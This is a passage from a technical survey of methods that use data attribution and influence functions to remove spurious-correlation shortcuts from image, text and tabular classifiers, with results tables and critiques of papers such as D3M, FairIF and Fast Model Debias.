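Deleting three of the nine aligned examples is enough to correct the prediction on the conflicting example, and deleting eight removes the shortcut. Deleting the ninth creates a shortcut in the opposite direction, and the model gets every aligned example wrong. Aligned examples are therefore harmful when all nine are present, but the last one is needed to prevent the reversed shortcut. D3M's scores don't reflect this change because they are computed only once, for the full training set.

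Real photographs differ from one another, so many aligned ones have positive scores and the rule keeps them. Still, it is safer to delete different numbers of examples, retrain a model for each number, and compare the models on validation data. Jain and colleagues did this on ImageNet, where the cut-off at zero deleted too many examples.

### How much of the gain is label cleaning?

Mislabelled examples tend to harm every group, so a method that deletes harmful examples will also remove label errors. To see what D3M was deleting on CelebA-Age, Jain and colleagues averaged Aᵢ over subpopulations defined by the age label and one other annotated trait. The five subpopulations with the lowest averages were people labelled young with grey or blond hair, and people labelled old with five o'clock shadow, bushy eyebrows or sideburns. Many of the images they inspected from the lowest-scoring subpopulations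 were mislabelled.

They then retrained after deleting only these five subpopulations. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%, about 12 of the 19 points that D3M gained. These 12 points can't all be credited to cleaner labels, because men with sideburns who are labelled old belong to an overrepresented group, and deleting them also weakens the correlation between age and gender.

The labelling errors may not all concern age. The paper's example is a person with platinum blond hair whom the dataset labels as grey-haired. The model never trains on the hair-colour label, so if the person's age label is correct, deleting them removes no labelling error from the data the model learns from.

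Another result suggests that a gain of this size doesn't require label cleaning. Training on random batches that represent all groups equally also reached 75.6% on CelebA-Age, even though it leaves the wrong labels in place. Label cleaning could still explain part of D3M's gain, since the two methods may reach the same accuracy in different ways. Correcting the age labels by hand and retraining on the full dataset would settle the question, but Jain and colleagues don't report such a test.

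Label errors are probably a smaller concern on Waterbirds, because the labels are based on the species of the bird that the researchers pasted in. The 29-point gain there is better evidence that deletion weakens a shortcut.

### Deletion on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Jain and colleagues used the groups that AUTO-D3M found, such as tench with and without a person in the picture. Working on one class at a time, they ran D3M with groups assigned by hand and AUTO-D3M with its own pseudo-groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the targeted class.

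| Class | Standard training | D3M, groups by hand | AUTO-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | 22.6% | 52.4% | 39.3% |
| Strawberry | 35.6% | 51.9% | 50.5% |
| Cauliflower | 63.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Tench | 78.1% | 86.9% | 80.0% |

Accuracy over all of ImageNet fell by at most 0.27 points, which Jain and colleagues consider insignificant. They may be right, since retraining alone causes some variation. But the fall of 0.26 points after the red-wolf correction amounts to 130 of the 50,000 test images, more than twice the 50 that show red wolves.

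The evaluation also uses only images of the targeted class. Deleting pictures of similar animals would make a network predict "red wolf" more readily, which would raise accuracy on red wolves of every colour. The results are consistent with this, because accuracy on the better-performing group also rose in three of the four classes, from 71% to 79% for red wolves. Precision, the share of "red wolf" predictions that are correct, would show whether this happened.

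### The cost of the scores

Jain and colleagues average the TRAK scores over 100 models trained on the full training set with different random seeds. For each model, they also compute a gradient for every training and validation example. On CelebA-Age, where training takes up to five passes through the data, training the 100 models takes up to 500 passes and computing the gradients takes at least another 100, compared with five for the final retraining.

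One can regroup the validation examples or change the number of deletions without recomputing the scores. Any other attribution method could also supply the scores, but one that takes less compute would probably give noisier rankings. The paper doesn't measure how quickly the gain disappears as the number of models falls.

### Reweighting for fairness measures

Other methods change the weights of training examples instead of deleting them. Most of these aim to improve fairness measures, which compare a model's behaviour between two values of a sensitive attribute such as gender. Such measures can improve even when worst-group accuracy doesn't. For example, if a classifier recognises 95% of waterbirds on water and 60% on land, lowering the first figure to 60% closes the gap.

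Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, guard against this outcome with a constraint on the validation loss. Let Fᵢ and Uᵢ be the estimated changes in the fairness gap and in the validation loss if training example i were removed, and let wᵢ be the amount by which its weight falls. They choose the w that solves

minimise Σ wᵢ subject to Σ wᵢFᵢ = −(current gap), Σ wᵢUᵢ ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1

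and retrain with weights 1 − wᵢ. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. If no solution closes the gap, the method reduces it as far as possible while limiting the total change in weights.

Li and Liu prove that, under mild conditions, there is a way to reduce the examples' weights that narrows the gap without raising the validation loss. The proof relies on influence estimates, so its result is only as accurate as they are. In the ten-example model, the bias is the change in the margin within a counterfactual pair, which is 0.860. The estimates imply that removing all nine aligned examples would lower the bias by only 0.281, so the programme would have no solution, although removing eight of them takes the bias to zero. Because the estimates are less accurate for large groups, Li and Liu loosen or tighten both constraints with two settings tuned on validation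 data.

They tested the method on four tabular datasets, including census records and criminal histories, with logistic regression and small neural networks. In most cases fairness improved and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. When Wang, Wu and He (2022) ran the same method as a baseline in *FairIF*, accuracy fell by about 1 point on two datasets and 3.5 on a third. Wang, Wu and He were promoting a competing method, but they had searched for good settings for this one.

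FairIF adjusts the weights of training examples both up and down. It aims to make the true positive rate and the true negative rate, the shares of positive and negative examples that the model classifies correctly, each equal across two groups of validation examples. It minimises the sum of the two squared gaps, as estimated by influence functions, plus a penalty that keeps the weights close to their original values. Because the rates change in jumps, the method replaces them with smooth approximations.

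On CelebA, FairIF reduced the difference in true positive rate between men and women from 0.498 to 0.315, while average accuracy stayed at 95.4%. Wang and colleagues found that FairIF mainly raised the weights of images of men with blond or white hair and lowered those of blond women. Both changes would weaken the link between gender and hair colour.

Another of their figures for CelebA, an average odds difference of 0.122, can't be right. They define this measure as half the sum of the gaps in the two rates, and one of those gaps is 0.315, so the result must be at least 0.157.

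FairIF and D3M both used an 18-layer residual network on CelebA, and their results differ as their aims would suggest. D3M's group accuracies average 91.1% with a minimum of 90.0%, so no group can exceed about 94% and the gap between blond men and blond women is at most 4 points. FairIF left a 31-point gap between the same two groups but lost almost no average accuracy.

FairIF's experiment with coloured digits addresses spurious correlations more directly. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the background colour matched the label in 85% of the images. The average odds difference fell from 0.043 to 0.004 for a convolutional network, but only from 0.065 to 0.053 for a simpler one. These gaps were small to begin with, so the experiment tests the method on a weak shortcut.

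*IFFair* (2025) reweights training examples to reduce the difference in influence between groups. It reports a better balance of fairness and accuracy than earlier preprocessing methods, on seven datasets and with four fairness measures.

### Trimming for accuracy, fairness and robustness

Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, use a deletion rule close to D3M's, but without weighting groups by their loss. They estimate how removing each training example would change a measure computed on a validation set, and any differentiable measure can be used. They then delete the most harmful examples up to a fixed budget, stopping early if no harmful ones remain. They applied the rule to logistic regression on CelebA, a set of toxic comments and two tabular datasets, with a budget of up to 5% of the training data.

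Trimming considerably improved fairness, measured by demographic parity, and resistance to deliberately altered inputs, while deleting the same number of random examples did not. Accuracy rose by about 10% on one dataset but hardly changed on the others, where Chhabra and colleagues suspect the models were already close to the best accuracy logistic regression allows.

Accuracy did improve on most datasets in a different experiment, where data arrived in batches and a third of the labels were wrong. This suggests that deletion aimed at average loss is useful mainly for cleaning labels. A shortcut improves average loss as long as the validation data share the correlation, so the scores must be computed for a measure that exposes the shortcut. Demographic parity is a poor choice when the label is more common in one group, as the section on attribution explained.

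Trimming was also tested against an attacker who adds training examples to make a model less fair. On a credit dataset, the attack widened the parity gap to 0.268. Deleting up to 10% of the training data reduced the gap to 0.005, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.0%. After a variant of the attack, though, trimming slightly widened the gap on one of the three datasets.

### Changing labels instead of deleting examples

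In *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, Kong, Shen and Huang (2022) relabel harmful training examples instead of removing them. They find the examples whose removal should lower the validation loss. With two classes, they flip these examples' labels and retrain. With more classes, they replace each label with a set of values that changes the example's loss from −log p to −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the original label.

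Relabelling has an advantage over deletion because it changes the total gradient more. Deleting an example removes its gradient from the total. Relabelling it also adds p/(1 − p) times the opposite gradient, where p is the probability the model gives the original label, so the effect is 1/(1 − p) times that of deletion. If p is 0.9, relabelling has ten times the effect. Kong and colleagues prove that relabelling all the harmful examples therefore lowers the test loss at least as much as deleting them. As with Li and Liu's theorem, the result depends on influence estimates, which are less reliable for larger changes.

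For wrong labels this is sensible, and robustness to label noise is one of the paper's main aims. For shortcuts it is risky. A gull over the sea may have a negative score because of its background, but its label is right. Flipping the label trains the model to call a gull a landbird. The ten-example model shows the consequences, compared with deletion and with a change of background:

| Change to the training set | Core weight | Spurious weight | Margin, conflicting |
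|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 0.215 | −0.102 |
| Delete three aligned examples | 0.372 | 0.179 | 0.013 |
| Flip the labels of two aligned examples | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.059 |
| Change the background of one aligned example | 0.416 | 0.140 | 0.136 |

All three changes correct the prediction on the conflicting example. Flipping labels gives the lowest spurious weight but also reduces the core weight by 30%, while the other two changes increase the core weight. Changing a single background gives the largest margin, but this requires a spurious attribute that can be edited.

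### Finding conflicting examples by self-influence

A different strategy is to find the conflicting examples and give them more weight. Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, look for them with a score that needs neither group labels nor a validation set. Self-influence estimates how much the loss on a training example would rise if that example were missing:

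I(z, z) = ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

A typical example has low self-influence because similar examples support the same prediction. Researchers commonly use high self-influence to find mislabelled examples, and conflicting examples should stand out for the same reason. In the ten-example model, self-influence is 0.05 for an aligned example and 3.17 for the conflicting one.

In real networks the separation was much poorer. Jung and colleagues tested Waterbirds, Colored MNIST and two other image datasets, selecting as many high-scoring images as there were conflicting ones. In most cases, fewer than 25% of the selected images were conflicting. They explain that a fully trained network has learned something about the core attribute. A gull in a desert still looks like a gull, so the network can partly predict its label from other gulls, which it can't do for a mislabelled gull.

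They therefore compute the scores on a network that is as biased as possible. They stop training after five passes through the data, when the network has learned the shortcut but little else, and use a loss that gives more weight to examples it already fits well. This raised precision. They then take the 100 highest-scoring images in each class, repeat the process with three networks, and keep only the images that appear in all three sets, which raised precision by a further 16% on average.

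The method's last step is to fine-tune the biased model briefly on the selected images and some of the remaining data, rather than retrain it from scratch. Jung and colleagues report that this also improves models that other methods have already corrected. The method takes little compute compared with D3M, because it needs only three briefly trained networks and calculates influence on the last layer alone.

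The method was inspired by the resemblance between mislabelled and bias-conflicting images, which becomes a weakness when a dataset has many wrong labels. Self-influence measures only how unusual an example is to the model, so a heavily biased network will give high scores to both kinds of image, and fine-tuning will then reinforce the labelling errors. CelebA-Age seems to have many wrong labels. D3M is less prone to this problem because its scores depend on whether an example helps the validation groups, and a mislabelled image usually does not.

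### Selecting data for language models

Language-model researchers also use attribution to choose training data. Jain and colleagues cite DsDm, which uses datamodels to select pretraining text, and LESS, which selects influential examples for fine-tuning on a target task. Both select data that improve performance, whereas removing a shortcut requires finding the data that cause a particular failure. One could adapt these methods by scoring fine-tuning examples for their effect on test cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as the HANS sentence pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

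D3M's result on MultiNLI is the closest evidence here that this would work, but its 9-point gain was the smallest of the four. With a larger language model, training 100 copies to average the scores would take a great deal of compute. Jiao and colleagues also found that attribution methods filter unsafe examples less well when harmless ones look similar, which would be a difficulty here too because aligned and conflicting sentence pairs can differ by a single word.

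## Can a trained model be corrected without retraining?

Fast Model Debias raised a trained network's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.4% to 87.2% by updating the network's last layer, which took about three minutes. Average accuracy on the whole test set fell by 1.5 points. The method began as a way of acting on influence scores, but its fastest version updates the network with a small set of counterfactual pairs and doesn't use the scores. Its developers did not compare this version with ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs.

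### Subtracting the effect of an example

An influence function estimates how far the weights would move if a training example were missing. One can therefore add the estimated shift to the trained weights and skip the retraining. Chen and colleagues built Fast Model Debias on this idea:

1. Measure the counterfactual bias on a set of pairs, and go on only if it exceeds a threshold.
2. Score every training example by its influence on that bias, as in the section on attribution.
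3. Take the K examples that increase the bias most and add up their estimated removal effects.

θ_new = θ̂ + (1/n) Σ over the K examples of H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_k, θ̂)

They call this a Newton update. Newton's method approximates the loss with a quadratic function and moves to that function's minimum. This update doesn't recompute the curvature without the deleted examples, as a full Newton step for a deletion would.

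Updates of this kind come from machine unlearning, which researchers first developed to remove people's data from a model on request. Tests designed for that purpose can overstate how well unlearning would remove a shortcut. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) reports that an influence-based method stayed within 2 units of retraining in model utility when a random 5% of the training points were removed. The examples behind a shortcut, however, resemble one another, and influence estimates are less reliable for groups of similar examples.

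### Three versions of the update

The formula above makes the model forget harmful examples. In a second version, Chen and colleagues replace each harmful example z_k by its conflicting counterpart z̄_k, such as the same digit in another colour:

θ_new = θ̂ + (1/n) Σ H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(z_k, θ̂) − ∇ℓ(z̄_k, θ̂)]

This removes the evidence for the shortcut and adds evidence against it. In the ten-example model, deletion and replacement err in opposite directions. The table compares the updated weights with the refitted ones, with every remaining example kept at weight 1/10.

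| Change to the training set | Update (core, spurious) | Refit (core, spurious) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328, 0.215 | 0.328, 0.215 |
| Delete one aligned example | 0.322, 0.207 | 0.322, 0.206 |
| Delete eight aligned examples | 0.281, 0.153 | 0.167, 0 |
| Replace one aligned example | 0.444, 0.124 | 0.416, 0.140 |
| Replace four aligned examples | 0.790, −0.148 | 0.500, 0 |

Deleting eight examples corrects too little, as the section on accuracy showed, while replacing four overshoots and creates a shortcut in the opposite direction.

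The third version applies the replacement formula to counterfactual pairs (cᵢ, c̄ᵢ) from a small outside dataset instead of to training examples. Chen and colleagues reason that changing the colour of an outside digit has much the same effect on the gradient as changing the colour of a training digit. The method can therefore be used when the training data are unavailable, and it doesn't require scoring the whole training set. However, the correction no longer attributes the bias to particular training examples. The bias measure determines whether the model is corrected, but it doesn't appear in the update.

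### The missing factor and the need to stop

As noted earlier, all three published updates omit the factor 1/n. Applied as published to the ten-example model, the formula for replacing one example gives weights of (1.484, −0.693), which reverses the shortcut and makes it more than three times as strong as the original. With 60,000 training digits, the update would be 60,000 times too large.

The experiments evidently didn't use the formula in this form. The paper's appendix lists 46 to 252 iterations for the outside-pair version on logistic regression, so the code probably takes many small steps. Anyone implementing the method has to choose the step size, which the printed algorithm omits.

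They also have to choose when to stop. Each step raises the loss on the aligned member of a pair and lowers it on the conflicting member, and the formula has no condition for stopping once the shortcut is gone. Suppose the replacement update is repeated in the ten-example model with a single outside pair, (1, 2) and (1, −2), using the factor 1/10 and recomputing the gradients each time. After three steps the weights are (0.580, −0.002), so the model barely uses the spurious input. After ten steps they are (0.602, −0.219), and the model relies on the spurious input as much as it did at the start, but with the opposite sign.

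Recomputing the Hessian as well seems to matter less. Chen and colleagues calculate its inverse once and keep it fixed. In their logistic regressions on census records and coloured digits, recomputing it changed accuracy by less than a percentage point and took longer.

### Results on images and census records

On CelebA, Chen and colleagues used 200 pairs and updated only the last layer of an 18-layer residual network. The table gives their results for hair colour. Group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy of the three retraining methods they tested.

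| Method | Worst group | Balanced test set | Whole test set | Counterfactual bias | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 47.4% | 66.3% | 94.9% | 0.421 | – |
| Group DRO | 84.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 0.321 | 28,860 |
| Fast Model Debias | 87.2% | 89.7% | 93.4% | 0.072 | 191 |

The difference in time matters most to someone who already has a trained model, because the 191 seconds don't include training the network. The lead over group DRO is also less certain than it looks, since Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues measured 88.9% for group DRO on CelebA.

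When the label was whether annotators had called a face attractive, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.6% to 68.2%. Accuracy on the whole test set also rose, from 77.4% to 81.0%, so the correction doesn't always lower it.

Chen and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on coloured digits and census records. The digit task used 5,000 pairs. The last column gives the accuracy of the most accurate retraining method in each comparison.

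| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias before | Bias after | Best retraining method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 99.5% aligned | 38.6% | 71.7% | 0.586 | 0.303 | 71.2% |
| Digits, 99% aligned | 51.3% | 80.0% | 0.493 | 0.204 | 80.4% |
| Digits, 95% aligned | 77.6% | 89.3% | 0.259 | 0.119 | 90.4% |
| Income, gender as the attribute | 85.4% | 81.9% | 0.0195 | 0.0005 | 84.1% |
| Income, race as the attribute | 84.6% | 83.8% | 0.0089 | 0.0013 | 84.1% |

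On the digits, the update matches retraining in under a minute, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for the most accurate alternatives. But it doesn't remove the shortcut, since at 99% alignment, changing a digit's colour still moves the predicted probability by 0.20 on average.

The income results are less impressive. Chen and colleagues point out that gender and race are correlated with income in the test data too, so a model that stops using them should lose some accuracy. But changing the gender entry moved the original network's output by only 0.02 on average, and removing this effect lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. A logistic regression on the same records, described in the appendix, had a larger initial bias of 0.049 but lost only 0.3 points. The network's accuracy loss therefore seems to come from how the update changes the network, and not only from the loss of useful information.

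A much simpler correction for such records is to give everyone the same gender entry. The two members of a pair differ only in that entry, so this would bring the bias to exactly zero. Other entries, such as occupation, could still reveal a person's gender, but the bias measure doesn't detect that under either correction. Chen and colleagues don't report this baseline.

They also applied the method to two language models, BERT and GPT-2, using pairs of sentences that differ in how stereotyped they are. They measured how often each model scored a stereotypical statement higher than an anti-stereotypical one, where the ideal is 50%. The rate moved closer to 50% for gender and religion in both models, for example from 60.3% to 57.8% for gender in BERT. For race, it rose slightly in BERT and from 58.9% to 60.4% in GPT-2. GPT-2's figures for gender after the correction are identical to those for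 race on both reported measures, which may be a copying error.

### Do the influence scores help?

If attribution is useful here, the versions that select harmful training examples should do better than the one that uses outside pairs. Chen and colleagues compared all three:

| Version | Accuracy | Counterfactual bias | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65.2% | 0.374 | – |
| Forget harmful training examples | 90.7% | 0.118 | 36.9 |
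| Replace them by conflicting counterparts | 91.2% | 0.102 | 39.6 |
| Use outside pairs | 90.4% | 0.105 | 0.059 |

The scores improve accuracy by less than a percentage point and take over 600 times as long. Chen and colleagues label this experiment Colored MNIST at 99% alignment, but accuracy before correction is 65.2% here and 51.3% for their network in that setting. The 65.2% matches their logistic regression for telling 3 from 8, so the comparison probably describes that simpler model. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the scores are worth computing for a deep network.

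There is also no comparison with replacing randomly chosen aligned examples. Most aligned digits contribute to the colour shortcut in a similar way, so replacing random ones might work about as well as replacing the highest-scoring ones. The choice of examples would matter more on photographs, where some aligned images contribute much more than others.

One result does suggest that the choice of examples matters. Chen and colleagues reached 87.9% accuracy when they selected harmful examples by their influence on counterfactual bias, but only 71.5% with demographic parity and 71.1% with equal opportunity. However, the bias they report for the best of these runs, 0.1051, is the same as for the outside-pair version, whose accuracy they give as 90.4%, so it is unclear which update produced that bias figure.

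### Updating more than the last layer

The update gets worse if it changes too many layers. On digits with 99% alignment, accuracy was 71.2% after correcting only the last layer and 74.2% after correcting the last two. With three layers, it fell to 61.5%, still better than the original 51.3%. The bias was lowest when only the last layer changed. Updating two or three layers also took over 100 times as long as updating one.

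Chen and colleagues suggest that influence estimates are less accurate in networks with several layers, which fits the findings of Basu and colleagues. With the earlier layers fixed, correcting the last layer amounts to correcting a logistic regression, where the estimates work well. The drop in accuracy from correcting more layers also depends on how biased the data are. At 95% alignment, the accuracy for one, two and three layers differed by less than a percentage point.

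The accuracy of 71.2% for the last layer is lower than the 80.0% in the main results for what appears to be the same correction. This experiment may have used only a few hundred pairs, since the correction took 3.75 seconds instead of 48 and the paper reports that time grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

Updating only the last layer does not change the features that earlier layers compute, including any that encode the colour or the person's gender.

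### Where the pairs come from

The correction uses information that the retraining methods don't. Chen and colleagues took the aligned member of every pair from the test split, and they don't state whether they left these images out when measuring accuracy. For the digits, the appendix lists 60,000 training images, 10,000 test images and 10,000 outside images. MNIST has only 70,000 digits, so the outside set must reuse some of them. Its size is consistent with 5,000 test digits, each shown in two colours.

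Reusing test digits may not have inflated the results much, because a last layer with only about 1,000 weights can memorise little about individual images when it is corrected on 5,000 pairs. CelebA is more worrying, because the correction used only 200 pairs for a last layer of about the same size. The appendix lists 9,867 test images, about half the official test set, and a sample of this size would contain around 90 blond men, the worst group. Every pair of blond people includes one blond man, so the pairs could cover a large part of that group if both members came from the test split.

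Even without overlap, worst-group accuracy measured on a group of 90 images would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. This is small compared with the 40-point gain but larger than the lead over group DRO.

The CelebA pairs are also inexact, since each shows two different people. The rise in worst-group accuracy shows that exact pairs aren't necessary, which makes the method more practical. But the update can't separate gender from other features that differ systematically between the two people, such as make-up or hair length, so it may also suppress the use of those features. The drop in counterfactual bias is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy, because the method appears to use the same pairs to measure and correct the bias.

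The most useful missing baseline is fine-tuning the last layer on both members of each pair, with their correct labels. The pairs balance the spurious attribute within each class, so the fine-tuning data would contain no shortcut. In the ten-example model, minimising the ordinary loss on (1, 2) and (1, −2) leads to weights of (1, 0), and further steps don't overshoot. Kirichenko and colleagues' success with last-layer retraining suggests this could work well in real networks. Without the comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the inverse Hessian and gradient subtraction, and how much from the pairs themselves.

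### The fair infinitesimal jackknife

A year earlier, *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) proposed a similar correction that does depend on training examples. The jackknife is a statistical technique that leaves out one observation at a time. The infinitesimal version reduces an observation's weight slightly and extrapolates to estimate the effect of removing it, as an influence function does.

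Their method reduces a fairness gap, either in demographic parity or in equalised odds. The latter adds up the differences between two groups in the rate of positive predictions, calculated separately for truly positive and truly negative examples. To get a usable gradient, they replace yes-or-no predictions by probabilities. The method then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the gap on validation data and multiply it by an approximate inverse Hessian, once for the whole training set.
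2. Take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient. This shows whether removing the example should narrow the gap.
3. Rank the harmful examples and add the estimated removal effect of the worst one to the original weights, then of the worst two, and so on.
4. Measure the gap on the validation data after each addition, and stop as soon as it no longer shrinks.

Sattigeri and colleagues prove that removing every harmful example gives the smallest gap if the response to removals is linear. In practice, they got better results by removing only the most harmful ones. One reason is that the linear estimate becomes less accurate as more examples are removed. Another is that the estimate can fall below zero, whereas the actual gap shrinks to zero and then widens in the other direction, so removing every harmful example can go too far.

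Their formula also omits the factor 1/n, but this is less serious than in Fast Model Debias because they multiply the update by a scaling factor chosen on validation data. They added the scaling factor because their approximation of the Hessian, built from products of gradients, can differ in scale from the true Hessian. The scaling factor and the stopping rule together protect the method from the overshooting seen in the ten-example model.

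Removing the influence of 500 training examples reduced the demographic parity gap on test data from 0.18 to 0.01 for income prediction and from 0.22 to 0.01 for public health insurance prediction. For toxic comments, the gap fell from 0.17 to 0.03. On the two tabular datasets, the method consistently produced smaller gaps than four other fairness methods. Applying those methods to the corrected network often gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than applying them to the original network.

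The more detailed results for toxic comments compare comments annotated as mentioning Muslims with all others. The researchers kept BERT fixed and trained a small classifier on its features. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments, so guessing would give 50%. The alternative in the third row adds the parity gap to the training loss as a penalty.

| Method | Accuracy, linear classifier | Parity gap, linear classifier | Accuracy, non-linear classifier | Parity gap, non-linear classifier |
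|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58.4% | 0.246 | 59.3% | 0.261 |
| Fair infinitesimal jackknife | 57.1% | 0.011 | 58.6% | 0.008 |
| Penalty on the gap | 57.5% | 0.185 | 58.2% | 0.054 |

The correction almost closes the gap and lowers accuracy by about a percentage point. But the classifiers could barely separate toxic from harmless comments before the correction, so they had little accuracy to lose. With equalised odds, the correction was less complete. The linear classifier's gap fell from 0.314 to 0.125, while its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 58.6%.

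The experiments also don't show whether the model relies less on the shortcut. Sattigeri and colleagues don't report worst-group accuracy, and demographic parity can count correct predictions as bias (see the section on attribution). Still, unlike the outside-pair version of Fast Model Debias, their correction identifies the training examples whose estimated effect it subtracts, so a person can inspect them.

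### A later test of Fast Model Debias

*Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal, 2025) compares Fast Model Debias with other unlearning methods. The paper describes Fast Model Debias as a Newton-style update but implements it through fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about the original method.

The first experiment used photographs of 200 bird species. The suspected shortcut was the bird's apparent distance, estimated from how much of the picture it fills. The correction was to resample the images so that close, middle and distant birds were equally common, then fine-tune the last layer. The second experiment used CIFAR-10 with a red patch on half of the training images of birds. The correction was to cover the patch and fine-tune the network to give similar features with and without it.

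The table compares this variant to retraining without the images that the researchers considered biased, which were the distant birds in the first dataset and the birds with patches in the second.

| Dataset and method | Test accuracy | Change in parity gap | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species, standard training | 78.7% | – | – |
| Bird species, variant of Fast Model Debias | 65.1% | −94.9% | 249 |
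| Bird species, retraining without distant birds | 63.0% | −94.5% | 222 |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 85.5% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, variant of Fast Model Debias | 80.4% | +34.7% | 296 |
| CIFAR-10, retraining without patched birds | 75.7% | −83.3% | 210 |

On bird species, the parity gap almost disappeared, but accuracy fell by nearly 14 points. On CIFAR-10, the gap widened by a third. Aylapuram and colleagues explain that covering the patch only where it occurred can teach the network that its absence indicates a bird. This is consistent with the ten-example model, in which too strong a correction reverses the shortcut. In both cases the variant was slower than retraining, so it lacked the speed that makes the original method attractive.

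The parity gap is also a doubtful measure of success on the bird data. Retraining without distant birds shrank the gap by 94.5%, but the model then recognised only 17.7% of distant birds, down from 80.7%.

Aylapuram and colleagues did not run Fast Model Debias on CelebA because they saw no simple way to make the counterfactual images, although Chen and colleagues had used approximate counterfactual pairs there. Aylapuram's team did test other methods on CelebA. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted examples, narrowed the parity gap by 97%, but accuracy on recognising smiles fell from 94.2% to 50.9%, about the same as guessing.

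### Tracing the fault to a layer

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, also correct a trained network, but they use attribution to identify layers rather than training examples. They compare the network's predictions for an image with a misleading feature and a copy without it, and estimate how much each layer contributes to the difference. They then edit the weights of the layer that contributes most, so that the features of the misleading image produce the output of the clean one. The edit is "rank-one", meaning that it adds a matrix built from two vectors. They repeat this until the predictions nearly agree or overall accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

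Yang, Akhtar and colleagues compared their edit with fine-tuning on cleaned images, which Chen and colleagues did not. One test used photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. The original network was correct on 87.5% of images with patches and 61.5% of images without them. Editing with ten cleaned images changed these figures to 62.5% and 61.0%, while overall accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.0%. Fine-tuning with ten images gave 83.0% with patches and 62.0% without. This is good evidence that a targeted edit can use a few examples more efficiently than fine-tuning. However, the researchers fine-tuned the last convolutional layer, not the final classifier. A coloured patch is also much easier to remove from an image than the background behind a bird or the gender of a face.

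## Is the shortcut removed from the model, or only left unused?

Most corrections seem to leave the spurious attribute in a network's features and mainly change how the last layer uses it. Further training on the original biased data then brings the shortcut back. None of the studies below tested influence tuning, D3M or Fast Model Debias, so the evidence comes from other correction methods.

A correction can leave the spurious attribute in one of three states. It is absent if a new classifier can't recover it from the network's features. It is unused if a new classifier can recover it but the network's last layer doesn't use it. It is suppressed if the last layer still responds to it, but too weakly to change most answers. Worst-group accuracy doesn't distinguish these states. The ten-example model classified the conflicting example correctly both after three deletions, when it still used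 the spurious input, and after eight, when it no longer did.

### Reading the attribute from the features

A probing classifier is a small classifier trained to predict the spurious attribute from the features of a fixed network. It is unrelated to the probe examples of earlier sections. Lu and Ji trained such classifiers on networks corrected by group DRO, by last-layer retraining on balanced data, by JTT (which retrains with more weight on the first model's mistakes) and by four unlearning methods. Within each class of Waterbirds, a linear probing classifier identified the background with 84.6% accuracy on average for the corrected networks, compared with 85.0% for a network with standard training. On CelebA, the figures for gender were 77.4% and 77.6%.

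Last-layer retraining can't change the features, so its result was certain in advance. The unlearning result is more informative because Lu and Ji had adapted those four methods to make the attribute hard to predict within each class. Accuracy hardly varied between methods, so the adapted versions evidently failed to do this, at least against a newly trained classifier.

Other work also suggests that corrections act mostly on the last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that group DRO learns core features of about the same quality as standard training does, and improves accuracy largely by weighting the learned features better. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that last-layer retraining works by reducing the weight on the neurons that carry the spurious feature.

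Correction can even make the attribute easier to detect. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) examines BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. With standard training, a model scored 38.9% on HANS pairs for which word overlap suggests the wrong answer, and a probing classifier detected overlap with 88.8% accuracy. With the most successful correction, these figures rose to 75.3% and 93.6%. This may be because a network has to detect overlap to treat overlapping pairs differently.

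### The Association Restoration Test

A probing classifier shows that the attribute is available, but not that the network's own last layer responds to it. Lu and Ji designed the Association Restoration Test to check this without training anything new. It has four steps:

1. Take the features h that reach the last layer, for held-out examples of one class c, and subtract their average μ_c. Remove half of whatever lies along the direction that separates the classes.
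2. Subtract the average for one attribute value from the average for the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u_c.
3. Skip the class if the two groups are less than half a standard deviation apart along u_c, or if either has fewer than 20 examples.
4. Amplify each test example's deviation from the class average along u_c, and apply the original last layer to the result:

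h′ = h + β u_c u_cᵀ(h − μ_c)

The default β of 2 triples the deviation. If the last layer ignores the attribute, this should make little difference.

The ten-example model shows how the test distinguishes a suppressed shortcut from an unused one. In this simplified version, u_c is the spurious input itself, and the class average over the original ten examples is 1.6. Amplification therefore moves the conflicting example's spurious input from −2 to −9.2, but an aligned example's only from 2 to 2.8.

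| Model | Margin on the conflicting example | Margin after amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.10 | −1.65 |
| Three aligned examples deleted | 0.01 | −1.28 |
| Eight aligned examples deleted | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The next table shows how many percentage points worst-group accuracy fell in Lu and Ji's networks. SpuCoDogs contains photographs of small dogs, mostly indoors, and big dogs, mostly outdoors. Balanced retraining restarts from ImageNet weights and trains on groups of equal size.

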